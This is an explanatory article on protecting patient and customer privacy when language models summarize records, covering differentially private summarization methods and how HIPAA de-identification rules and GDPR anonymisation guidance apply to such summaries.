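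Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope with Urania on six collections, including about 13,000 questions from online banking customers, which Calliope sorted under headings such as disputed transactions and account security. Calliope's descriptions made it much easier for a model to tell which category a set of documents came from, and side-by-side comparisons, some with human raters, favoured Calliope overall. Calliope was tested at total privacy budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10, and Urania had twice the budget in each comparison. On a collection of over a million short requests, Calliope cost about $175 to run and Urania about $40.

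The threshold keeps out the false winners, but it is high. With five keywords per document, ε = 1 for the counts and δ at one in a million, a noisy count has to exceed about 80. Even a keyword that appeared in all 40 of the department's notes would not pass. The model then proposes categories from its general knowledge. Cohen and colleagues consider this a mild failure, since the categories still make sense and the software can still count how many documents fit each one. But a manager would need to know that the model supplied the list of reasons and that only the noisy counts came from the patients.

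### Protecting a person with many records

Urania and Calliope both protect a single conversation or document, but a hospital must protect each patient and a bank each customer. For a patient with five notes, even Urania's strictest setting would mean an ε of 25. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that one person's conversations can affect both the choice of centres and the counts in several groups, so limiting that person's influence requires controlling both steps.

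Razeghi's own system, DP-SPIN, uses a fixed list of concepts instead of groups. Someone writes the list beforehand without looking at the private records. Each record gets a total weight of at most 1, divided among a few concepts. To protect people, the software shrinks a person's weights if their total across all records exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, a patient with five notes about infections adds 1 to "infection" instead of 5. The software sums the weights over all patients, adds noise, and passes only the leading concepts and their noisy totals to the writing model.

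This could work even for the department. Suppose the list has 15 common reasons for returning to hospital and each patient counts toward one. At ε = 2, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7. That is a fifth of the noise in Urania's keyword counts, because one patient can change the totals by 1 instead of 5. If 12 patients came back with an infection, the noisy total would be within 1 of the truth about 86% of the time. Seeing the totals could raise a 1% suspicion about any patient to at most 7%.

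Software also checks the finished text and rejects a draft that mentions a concept outside the released list, gives a wrong number or reverses a comparison. This catches invented statements, but the noisy totals may still put two similarly common reasons in the wrong order.

Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but that test protected only individual complaints. Only the tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews protected all of a person's records together, so it is still unknown how well the method works for patients or bank customers with many records.

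A fixed list suits medicine and banking because both already have public classifications of diagnoses, procedures and complaint types. But such a list cannot reveal a cause it doesn't include. If a faulty batch of dressings were infecting patients, the total for "infection" would rise, and someone would have to read the notes to find out why.

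## What HIPAA requires of a summary

A summary can comply with HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, and still name the patient. HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits who may use or receive protected health information (PHI) and for what purpose, and treatment is a permitted purpose. If the department with the 40 discharge notes is in an American hospital, the doctor who continues the engineer's treatment may receive the name, dates, town and diagnosis without the engineer's written permission. The hospital has to keep the summary secure and send it to the right person, but doesn't have to de-identify it.

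The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, explains in its guidance on de-identification that PHI is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. A hospital bill is PHI, but a phone book isn't, because nothing in it connects the names with health. A report that the members of a health plan are 45 years old on average isn't PHI either, because nobody could identify a member from it. The same isn't true of every average, as the engineer's 26-day stay showed.

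The rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process billing data, and health care providers that bill electronically. HHS calls these covered entities. The rule also applies to their business associates, the outside companies that handle PHI for them. HIPAA generally doesn't cover a court or bank that summarizes its own files, even if they contain medical notes.

The manager's request falls under "health care operations", which include planning and quality control, so the hospital may use PHI for it. To share PHI with the outside researcher, the hospital needs the engineer's written authorization or a waiver from a review board. Otherwise, it must send a text with fewer identifiers.

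### The minimum necessary

When covered entities use, disclose or request PHI, they must make reasonable efforts to limit it to the minimum needed for the purpose. This standard doesn't apply when a hospital discloses PHI to a health care provider for treatment, so the hospital doesn't have to decide which laboratory results the next doctor needs.

The exception covers only disclosures to providers and requests from them, and a company that runs a language model doesn't treat patients. A clerk who pastes the engineer's ten-year file into a prompt to summarize one stay may therefore breach the standard, even though the doctor could lawfully have received the whole file. The manager's summary must also meet the standard, so it shouldn't include names or family histories.

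In 2021, HHS proposed a set of changes that included another exception, for coordinating an individual patient's care. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that a health plan's care coordination counts as health care operations, so the standard applies when, for example, an insurer wants a summary of the engineer's stay to arrange help at home. HHS published the final version of the changes in November 2026, and an insurer should confirm that it includes the exception before relying on it.

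### The model provider's contract

A company that processes discharge notes on its servers for a hospital is a business associate and has to sign a business associate agreement before it receives them. *HIPAA and AI in 2026* (2026), a guide by the IT company ITECS, cites HHS guidance that a cloud provider storing electronic PHI is generally a business associate even if the data is encrypted and the provider can't read it. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers needs no agreement with the model's developer, because the developer never receives the notes.

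The Privacy Rule prescribes the main terms of the agreement. The provider may use PHI only as the contract or the law allows. It must protect the data, report breaches, hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible. These terms leave three matters open:

- **Retention:** The duty to return or destroy PHI begins when the contract ends. Under a three-year contract, prompts could stay in the provider's logs for three years unless the hospital negotiates a shorter period.
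- **Training on inputs:** The rule doesn't mention training. A provider needs permission in the contract to use the notes for its own purposes, and it is debatable whether a vague clause about "improving services" is enough. A clause about de-identification may matter more. HHS explains that a business associate may de-identify PHI for a hospital only if the agreement authorizes this, and that the Privacy Rule doesn't restrict the use of de-identified information. A provider with broad rights to de-identify notes could therefore train a model on a version of the engineer's note that still contains the job and the rare disease.
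- **Subcontractors:** A company that sells a summarizing tool may send each prompt to a separate model developer, which may rent its servers from a third company. Each must sign an agreement with the one before it, but the hospital has no automatic right to approve them or to receive a list.

Even with a signed agreement, the hospital would be responsible if a clerk sent the model far more than the task required or emailed the doctor's version of the summary to the researcher.

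### Safe Harbor, line by line

Information that a hospital has de-identified is no longer PHI, and the Privacy Rule offers two ways to de-identify it. The simpler one, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier and to have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

The list covers names, places smaller than a state, dates more specific than a year, telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, and medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers. It also covers vehicle and device identifiers, web and IP addresses, biometric data such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs. The last item is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also remove these identifiers for the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

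The next table applies the list to the engineer's note. It also includes the limited data set, a version with some identifiers removed that a hospital may give to researchers under a contract. The treating doctor may receive every line.

| Detail in the note | Limited data set | Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Keller | Remove | Remove, including the initials |
| Record number | Remove | Remove |
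| Spouse's name | Remove | Remove |
| Surgeon's name | May stay | May stay |
| Marden | May stay | Remove, though the state may stay |
| 17 August to 12 September 2026 | May stay | Shorten to "2026" |
| 26 days in hospital | May stay | May stay, because it is a duration |
| Aged 43 | May stay | May stay, because only ages over 89 need grouping |
| Haemoglobin 7.1 on 19 August | May stay | Keep the value, remove the day and month |
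| Retired engineer | May stay | Depends on what the hospital knows |
| The rare disease | May stay | Depends on what the hospital knows |

Parts of an identifier also count, and HHS gives a patient's initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number as examples. Vague wording can also break the rule. "From the north of the county" describes an area smaller than a state, and "in summer 2026" is more specific than a year. Shifted dates are arguably derived from the real ones, so a hospital that uses them can defend its compliance more easily with an expert's approval. A code such as PERSON-7 is acceptable if the hospital doesn't derive it from information about the patient and doesn't disclose the key.

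Safe Harbor applies to free text as well as database columns. A hospital must remove an identifier wherever it occurs, if it is recognizable as one. In one of HHS's examples, the hospital must remove a free-text mention that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. In another, it may keep "Newark, NJ" because the intake notes contain only those words, which could refer to the patient's home, an earlier clinic or the site of a car accident.

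A language model can undo that second result by turning the stray words into "a patient from Newark", which gives the summary a recognizable identifier that the note did not contain. A hospital that cleans only the note would miss this identifier, so the hospital has to check the summary too.

The rule also sets no acceptable rate of missed identifiers. Burkin's best toolkit missed almost three per discharge summary, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to remove them all. If the researcher's summary still contains the engineer's name, the summary is still PHI. Sending it without permission is a disclosure, and the hospital may have to report it to the engineer.

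### What the hospital actually knows

After the removals, the engineer's summary might read, "A 43-year-old retired engineer with the disease spent 26 days in hospital in 2026." Whether this meets Safe Harbor depends mostly on the second condition, which concerns actual knowledge. HHS defines this as clear and direct knowledge that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify the patient.

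HHS describes several cases in which a hospital has such knowledge. In one, the record describes the patient as a former president of the state university. In another, the recipient is an employee who would recognise a relative from the sequence of operations. In a third, the patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the hospital knows that the press reported it. In a fourth, someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table that could be used to identify the patients.

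The last case could easily apply to a researcher who studies a rare disease. If the department knows that the researcher keeps a register of patients' names, ages and occupations, it can't rely on Safe Harbor for this summary. Without that knowledge, the summary may well qualify, even though neighbours would recognise the engineer at once.

A hospital does not gain actual knowledge just by reading about successful attacks. HHS states that a hospital that knows of re-identification studies does not have to presume that every recipient has the abilities those studies describe. The experiments in which language models named people from interviews or forum posts would therefore not disqualify the engineer's summary. But if the department gave this summary to a model with web search and the model returned the engineer's name, the department would have actual knowledge. On this reading, the rule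 discourages hospitals from testing their summaries, because it puts those that do in a worse legal position than those that don't.

### An expert's finding of "very small" risk

The other way to de-identify information is expert determination. Someone with suitable knowledge of statistical methods must find that there is at most a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results, and HHS may ask to see them. HHS doesn't require a particular degree or certificate, but in an investigation it would review the expert's training and experience.

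HHS sets no number for "very small" risk and no minimum k for k-anonymity, because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can find. It suggests that experts consider three things about each detail: whether it stays the same over time, whether other sources link it to a name, and how well it distinguishes one person from others. A blood glucose level does little to identify a patient because it changes and few outsiders can look it up. The combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%.

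Suppose that 600 people in the country have the engineer's disease, spread evenly over ages 0 to 79. Seven or eight of them are 43, and probably no more than one of those is a retired engineer, so an expert would probably reject the Safe Harbor version. If the summary gives the age only as "forties" and omits the job, it fits about 75 people. Someone with a list of all 600 would then have a 1.3% chance of picking the engineer from those 75, and the expert would have to decide whether that risk is very small for this researcher.

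If nobody knows how many people have the disease, HHS's guidance suggests a stricter answer. In its example, a dataset contains one 25-year-old man from a certain region, and the expert cannot know that four others live there. The expert assumes he is the only one and recommends removing his record. By the same logic, the expert might tell the department not to release the engineer's summary at all.

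Experts can also limit how long a finding lasts, since computers and public data change. They must consider whether a recipient could combine a new release with earlier ones, so an expert would have to assess the department's monthly summaries together.

### Certifying a differentially private summary

The manager's summary doesn't need an expert while it stays inside the hospital for planning, but it would need one if the hospital wanted to publish it under this route. The expert normally has to guess what else a recipient could find out. Differential privacy removes the need for that guess, and the expert could document the limit it sets, such as the rise from 1% to at most 7% in the example with 15 reasons for returning.

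HHS's guidance doesn't rule this out. HHS requires no particular method, lists random changes to values among the usual techniques, and lets an expert use a technical proof that nobody can merge two datasets to identify a patient. But the guidance describes k-anonymity and never mentions differential privacy, so there is no officially accepted ε, and a large ε guarantees little. The expert also has to relate ε, which limits how much one record can affect the output, to the rule, which is about identifying a patient. The 7% depends on the reader's initial suspicion.

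Another objection is that a language model may write different text each time, so it is unclear what the expert should test. With an ordinary model, the expert can only check samples, and the result might not hold after the provider updates the model.

This objection is much weaker against a model that writes only from noisy totals, since new wording then leaves ε unchanged. The expert can examine the procedure instead of the texts, and HHS refers to determinations about a dataset or "the method that generated such a data set". The expert would still have to check that the software limits each patient's total influence and adds the noise correctly, and that nobody adds original notes to the final prompt. With a small ε, this would probably be among the better-documented findings a hospital could offer, but the hospital would have no clear precedent from HHS for relying on it.

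### The limited data set as a middle course

A limited data set leaves out 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, street addresses and record numbers, but it can include towns, ZIP codes, exact dates and ages. A hospital may disclose it only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient must first sign a data use agreement, promising to use the data only for the agreed purpose, to protect it, and not to identify or contact the patients. The data is still PHI, so the minimum necessary standard applies.

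The researcher could therefore receive the start and end dates of the engineer's antibiotic and rash. Safe Harbor would reduce each date to "2026". The department should still leave out Marden if the research has nothing to do with place.

A limited data set also requires a data use agreement, which restricts what the recipient may do with the data. HHS allows hospitals to ask for such an agreement with de-identified data, but doesn't require one. HIPAA doesn't stop an outside researcher who receives a Safe Harbor summary from posting it online or asking a model with web search whom it describes. For a patient with a rare disease, a contract with one known researcher is probably safer than a shorter summary that anyone may pass on.

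### An old list and new readers

The Privacy Rule dates from 2000, long before a language model could read a note and search the web for the patient. HHS's guidance still uses the 2000 census for its list of 17 three-digit ZIP codes that hospitals must replace with 000 because too few people live there. A more serious criticism is that the 18 items to be removed are mostly things that software can match or look up. To identify the patient, a model can use the ordinary facts that remain, such as a job, a family history and a sequence of illnesses.

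The defence of Safe Harbor is that a fixed list gives certainty. HHS says it meant the method to be simple, so it doesn't expect hospitals to anticipate what every recipient could do. A small clinic can apply the list without hiring a statistician. HHS also acknowledges that both methods leave some risk of identification. The record of known attacks that Ford and colleagues cite somewhat supports this view.

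Safe Harbor works better for tables than for free-text summaries, where software can miss a name. Its list of identifiers is also open-ended, because it includes any other unique identifying characteristic, which could be almost anything in a doctor's account of someone's life. A hospital that sends free-text summaries outside should treat Safe Harbor as a minimum and ask an expert about unusual patients.

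### What HHS has done about AI

HHS's recent work on AI has done little to settle these questions. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) is a letter about discrimination, not de-identification. In December 2025, HHS asked for public comments on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, but a request for comments creates no duties for hospitals. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) urged HHS to put privacy first. Olsen's *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (2026) reports that the health sector wanted coordination across agencies, support with governance and help evaluating AI tools.

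HIPAA enforcement has so far dealt with older kinds of failures. Physicians Practice (2026) describes a $10,000 settlement with a company that hadn't analyzed its security risks, an amount reduced because of the company's finances. The case didn't involve AI, but the article argues that organizations should include generative AI in their risk analysis. For a summarizer, this would mean examining the prompts, logs and drafts as well as the finished text. The HHS website also lists a proposed, stricter Security Rule, which hospitals don't have to follow unless it becomes final.

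The November 2026 changes to the Privacy Rule are final. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that covered entities then have 180 days, until mid-July, to comply. They will have to answer patients' requests for their records within 15 days instead of 30. The new definition of an electronic health record includes records that clinicians create or consult, so it probably covers a model's summary that the hospital keeps in the engineer's file. The engineer could then ask for the summary and check it for errors.

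Pennic also reports that hospitals get extra time to amend qualifying business associate agreements. A hospital that has to reopen its contract with a model provider could also add terms on logs, training and subcontractors.

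## What the GDPR requires of a summary

A hospital in the EU that wants to share the engineer's summary might argue that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't cover it:

1. The summary names nobody.
2. Text that names nobody is anonymous.
3. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous text, so it doesn't apply to the summary.

The hospital has to check every summary for names, since models and redaction tools let some through. A summary without names can still identify a patient through other details, as in "A 43-year-old retired engineer from Marden with the disease spent 26 days in hospital in 2026." Even when a summary is anonymous, the GDPR applies to the hospital's work in producing it, because that involves processing a patient's data.

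### A press release without a name

The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and ordinary facts can make a person identifiable. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, asked whether readers of an EU body's press release could reasonably identify the unnamed person it described by combining the text with information on the internet. The European Data Protection Board adds that the release was intended for journalists, so the Court had to consider investigative journalists, who are better at research than most people. A hospital that publishes a summary must likewise consider its most capable readers.

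The risk of identification doesn't have to be zero. A way of identifying someone doesn't count if the risk is insignificant in practice, because the law prohibits it or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The EDPB warns against assuming that readers have no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and people can also identify someone by accident. It expects AI agents to make identification even cheaper. An EU hospital has to consider the experiments in which agents named people from their forum posts, while an American hospital that relies on Safe Harbor can set them aside.

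### Coded comments about a failed bank

Whether a text is personal data also depends on who holds it. The leading case is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The SRB, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, each with a random code in place of a name. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. Some of the commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, agreed.

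The Court of Justice of the EU held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided it could neither undo the coding nor identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking with other data. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but courts interpret its definitions the same way as the GDPR's.

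The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte. That duty arises when an organization collects the data, so the Court judged it from the SRB's perspective, regardless of what Deloitte could find out later. A hospital therefore has to tell patients which kinds of recipient will get their data, even if those recipients couldn't identify anyone. The Court held that the relevant perspective depends on the circumstances. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) incorrectly describes the ruling as making the recipient's perspective decisive.

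The summary of the engineer's note is personal data for the hospital, because the hospital has the original in its archive. The outside researcher works independently, so the EDPB would judge from the researcher's perspective whether the summary is personal data. A researcher with a register of patients, or a model with web search, could probably identify the engineer from age, job, town and disease.

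Whether the summary is personal data also depends on who the researcher is likely to share it with. If the researcher is reasonably likely to pass it to a colleague who grew up in Marden and could recognise the engineer, the summary is personal data for the colleague and, indirectly, for the researcher.

### Why the model provider can't claim ignorance

Suppose the hospital replaces the engineer's name with PERSON-7, keeps the key, and sends the note to a company that runs a language model. The company can't look up PERSON-7, so it might cite *EDPS v SRB* and argue that it holds no personal data.

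The EDPB rejects this argument for companies that act on someone else's behalf. The hospital decides why and how to process the data, so it is the controller and the company is its processor. Data that is personal for a controller is also personal for its processor, since otherwise a hospital could avoid the law by outsourcing.

The Court of Justice of the EU has not confirmed this rule. The EDPS had argued that a full assessment of what Deloitte could find out was unnecessary, because Deloitte was not a controller and was under contract to the SRB. The Court decided the case without examining that argument. A provider could still challenge the EDPB's interpretation, but a hospital shouldn't build a system that depends on the challenge succeeding.

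As a processor, the provider needs a contract that limits it to the hospital's documented instructions, and it must keep the data secure, report breaches to the hospital, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It also needs the hospital's authorization before it brings in a subcontractor, which HIPAA doesn't require. A provider that uses the notes to train its own models becomes a controller for that use, because it has chosen the purpose itself. It then needs its own legal basis for the training, and the hospital needs one for allowing it.

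### The three criteria

In its July 2026 draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, the EDPB translated the legal test into three technical criteria. Under the draft, text that meets all three is anonymous. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a final version since.

No Record Isolation means the data contains no combination of details that is unique to one person. PPC Land describes the EDPB's example of a table that fails this test. It lists the sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis of five patients, and all five records are different. No Linkage means nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person elsewhere. A board game shop's sales data fails this test if customers also list their games on a public website.

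No Inference means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. A meaningful one relies on the data, goes beyond what anyone could infer from general knowledge, and could affect that person's rights or interests.

| Criterion | The engineer's summary | The summary of all 40 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Fails, because every detail belongs to one person | Passes if it contains only group figures, fails if it describes one patient |
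| No Linkage | Fails if a disease register or online profile has the same age, job and town | Passes if it contains only group figures, since there are no records to match |
| No Inference | Fails, because a neighbour who recognises the engineer learns the disease | Fails if a reader can work out one patient's value from the group figures |

The first criterion fits tables better than texts about one patient. A summary of a single record apparently can't pass it, because the patient's details are unique when nobody else is in the summary.

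A summary that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, so the hospital then has to check whether someone could actually single out the patient. PPC Land gives the example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but nothing connects the answers to a person, so the data can still be anonymous. A summary that reported only a fever on day 3 and an antibiotic until day 6 might also be anonymous. The engineer's summary is not, because people in Marden know the engineer's age and job.

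The hospital has to protect every patient in the collection summary. The EDPB treats a whole dataset as personal data if one person in it is identifiable, unless the organization handles the parts separately. A sentence about the only patient with the rare disease would therefore bring the 40-patient summary under the GDPR, and the simplest fix is to delete that sentence.

A lucky guess doesn't count as identification. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone estimates the salaries of all the employees of a large organization and gets one right. The technique doesn't make the data personal, because they can't tell which estimate is correct.

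A hospital can apply the criteria in two ways. In the simplified approach, it asks whether anyone at all could identify a patient. In the contextual approach, it asks this about each reader who might realistically get the text.

The EDPB illustrates the contextual approach with a research institute that has a table of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Anyone who knew a patient's sex, year of birth and postcode, and knew that the patient was in the table, could learn the diagnosis. The institute concludes that no likely reader knows who is in the table, because its researchers never met the patients and a leaked copy is very unlikely to reach the patients' friends. The department with 40 notes can't draw the same conclusion, because its manager can find out who was on the ward. Figures that would be anonymous at a distant institute may therefore be personal data when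 the manager has them.

### Two totals and one salary

The salary example in the EDPB's draft shows how a total can be safe for one reader but not for another. A company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000. An internal report gives the total for five of them as €480,000, so a reader who has access to that report can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

Even if the company rounded both totals to the nearest €10,000, they would show that the salary is between €60,000 and €80,000. The EDPB only requires an attack's result to be close and reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, and a rival company that wanted to hire the sixth engineer could probably use that range.

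The subtraction requires the internal report. If the report is public, the published total fails No Inference for everyone. If only the finance department can read it and the information isn't available elsewhere, the total fails for the finance department and passes for the public.

The hospital manager is in the same position as the finance department, because the manager can calculate the engineer's 26-day stay from the two averages. Someone who has only the second summary can't. A summary that was anonymous for a reader last month can therefore become personal data for that reader when this month's arrives.

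### With and without one person's records

To decide whether an inference really comes from a person's data, the EDPB would ideally trace how someone draws it. If automated processing is too opaque for that, which is usually true of a language model, it suggests a comparison. A footnote sets this out for a man named John Smith:

- D is the original data, and D′ is the same data with everything about John Smith removed.
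- A is the procedure that produces the published text, so the two versions of the text are A(D) and A(D′).
- S is some property of John Smith, such as a diagnosis.

If a reader can infer S in the same way from A(D′) as from A(D), the inference doesn't come from John Smith's data, but if it works only with A(D), the published text relates to him. In the salary example, removing the sixth engineer lowers the published total to €480,000 and the subtraction gives zero, so the inference relied on that engineer's record.

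If the company has already deleted the original data, it can't run the comparison. It may instead show that the reader could have reached the same conclusion from general knowledge.

The comparison resembles differential privacy, which also limits how much difference one record can make. But the two compare different things and allow different amounts of difference.

| | EDPB's comparison | Differential privacy |
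|---|---|---|
| Data | The actual records, with and without one person's | Every possible pair of datasets that differ in one record |
| What should stay the same | A particular inference about that person | The probability of every possible set of outputs |
| Permitted difference | No number | A factor of e^ε, plus δ |
| The reader's other knowledge | Whatever relevant readers could reasonably obtain | Anything at all |

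A summary can pass the comparison without being differentially private. Suppose 4,000 patients stayed 6.2 days on average, rounded to one decimal. The engineer's 26-day stay raises the exact average by about 0.005, so the rounded figure is almost certainly 6.2 with or without it, and the reader learns nothing about the engineer. But for some other set of 4,000 patients, one person's stay would change the rounded average from 6.2 to 6.3. Differential privacy doesn't allow that change at any finite ε, because the procedure uses no randomness.

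A differentially private summary can also fail the comparison, because at ε = 10 the definition allows a reader's suspicion about the engineer to rise from 1% to 99.6%.

The hardest case is when all 40 patients carry the resistant bacterium, since a neighbour can then infer the engineer's test result even from a noisy count. Differential privacy permits this, and the footnote about John Smith seems to allow it too, because the inference works without the engineer's record. But the EDPB limits that exception to knowledge about the population at large, which it defines as a large group whose features someone estimates from a sample. Thirty-nine patients on one ward don't fit that definition well, and the draft doesn't settle whether the exception applies to them.

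The EDPB does not endorse a particular ε as protection against inference. It comes closest to setting a threshold when it says that data should relate to a person only if it leads to a "significantly different" belief, on which someone might act. A hospital that relies on differential privacy would have to translate its ε into a limit on how much a belief could change, such as from 1% to at most 7%, and argue that the change is insignificant. It should calculate ε per patient rather than per note, because the EDPB counts everything known to relate to one individual as a single record.

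### A promise not to identify anyone

The hospital could ask the researcher to sign a promise not to identify the engineer, as HIPAA requires for a limited data set. The promise would not make the summary anonymous under the GDPR. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches. It doesn't extend that assumption to contracts, because the parties can change or ignore them. A contract can only supplement technical measures. The promise would protect the engineer in practice, but the hospital would still be sharing personal data.

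A dispute about Google has called this position into question. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, requires Google to share anonymised search and click data with rival search engines. In a May 2026 letter to the European Commission, Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, accepted that contracts could reduce the risk that remains after Google has altered the data. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Brussels lawyer Peter Craddock sees an open conflict between the letter and the July guidelines, and that he called the letter "a careful yet awkward attempt to comfort the Commission".

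The conflict is narrower than that suggests. In both documents, the EDPB requires technical changes to the data first and gives contracts a supporting role. Talus also limits the concession to contracts that a binding EU act imposes, and warns that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere. Craddock's criticism is stronger on the data itself, because the EDPB called Google's click data "highly unique" and still accepted that contracts could help make it anonymous. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* takes the opposite view, and its title states the same principle as the cinema survey. But The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reports Google's warning that someone could reverse the Commission's proposed anonymisation in two hours.

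The Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July. Rijo reports that the Commission accepted some of the EDPB's requests, such as deleting timestamps. The EDPB had also suggested adding noise to the click data, but Rijo found no sign of this in the published accounts. This doesn't help the hospital much, because no EU act of this kind supports its contract with the researcher.

According to the letter, Google has to anonymise the data only for the person who searches, and the GDPR still protects anyone the search is about. The engineer's discharge note mentions a spouse, so the hospital can't treat a summary as anonymous until it has checked for relatives too.

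### Anonymizing a record is itself processing

The GDPR applies while the hospital reads a note about a patient, sends it to the model and removes the identifiers, even if the resulting summary is perfectly anonymous. According to the EDPB, anonymization therefore needs a legal basis, and for health data it also needs one of the exceptions to the GDPR's general ban on processing such data.

The hospital can usually rely on its existing legal basis if the anonymization is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. A summary of the ward's work for the manager may qualify if planning is one of the purposes for which the hospital holds the notes. An anonymized summary for an outside researcher has a different purpose, so the hospital has to justify it separately.

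The hospital must also tell patients that it produces anonymous data from their records, and document how it produced and tested that data. The EDPB objects to calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified. An American hospital can correctly call the Safe Harbor version of the engineer's summary de-identified, but the same label could mislead patients in the EU.

If an anonymous text becomes identifiable, for example because technology improves, it becomes personal data again and the controller is accountable for what happens to it. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that was not anonymous.

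### When a trained model is anonymous

A hospital that fine-tunes a summarizer on its notes has to ask whether the model itself contains personal data. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

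- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- that the model produces the person's data in answer to a prompt, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it

Regulators judge each case individually. They can look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, how well the model withstood known attacks, and how thoroughly the developer documented all this.

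The family-practice model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained would clearly fail the opinion's test, since it reproduced passages from patients' notes. A hospital that gave such a model to a partner would be sharing its patients' data. Canary tests and attacks that a hospital runs on its own model are therefore good engineering practice and also provide legal evidence. A low rate of extraction is not enough, because the opinion's test applies to every individual, including the one patient with an unusual note.

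### What the law asks of a summary that stays personal

The treating doctor's summary has to be about the engineer, so the hospital must comply with the GDPR. The law prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. One exception covers processing for diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, if someone bound by professional secrecy does the processing or is responsible for it. This exception can cover both the doctor's summary and the manager's.

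The researcher needs a different exception, such as the engineer's explicit consent, or an EU or national law that permits research with suitable safeguards. National laws can add conditions for health data, so the rules may differ between France and Germany.

The GDPR also requires data minimization, under which personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Unlike HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, this rule has no exception for treatment. The doctor may need the engineer's exact laboratory results and former job, but probably not the spouse's name.

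The rule applies to the prompt as well as the summary. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend deciding precisely what to collect, filtering out unneeded categories, and then anonymizing or pseudonymizing the rest where feasible. This advice is for companies that gather training data, but the same order makes sense for a hospital that selects notes for a summarizer. The GDPR still applies to a pseudonymized note, but pseudonymizing it reduces the harm if a copy leaks.

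The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so a summary can break the law if it includes a detail from another patient's note or an illness the model invented. Patients can ask for a copy of their summary and have errors corrected. A hospital must also assess the risks to patients before it starts using a model on health records on a large scale.

### The proposed change to the definition

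The definition of personal data may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to PPC Land, under the proposed text, information would not be personal data for an organization that lacks means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. A later recipient having such means would not by itself make the information personal data for that organization.

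The first part largely follows *EDPS v SRB*, but the second goes further. Under current case law, the engineer's summary can be personal data for a researcher who couldn't identify anyone but is likely to pass it to someone who could. That researcher might have no GDPR duties under the Commission's text. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the second part contradicts the ruling.

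The national governments have since agreed on a joint position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymization. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned. Until the EU adopts a new text, a hospital has to apply the current definition.

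## When to withhold raw values from the model

HIPAA and the GDPR both limit what a hospital may put in a prompt, and the surest way to stay within those limits is to leave raw values out. A model can almost never leak an exact value it didn't receive. If a patient's haemoglobin of 7.1 isn't in the prompt, the model can write "7.1" only by chance or because the value was in its training data.

Withholding a raw value hides the value itself more reliably than it hides what the value means. If a hospital deletes the haemoglobin result but leaves in "two units of blood, then iron tablets", the model can still write that the patient was anaemic.

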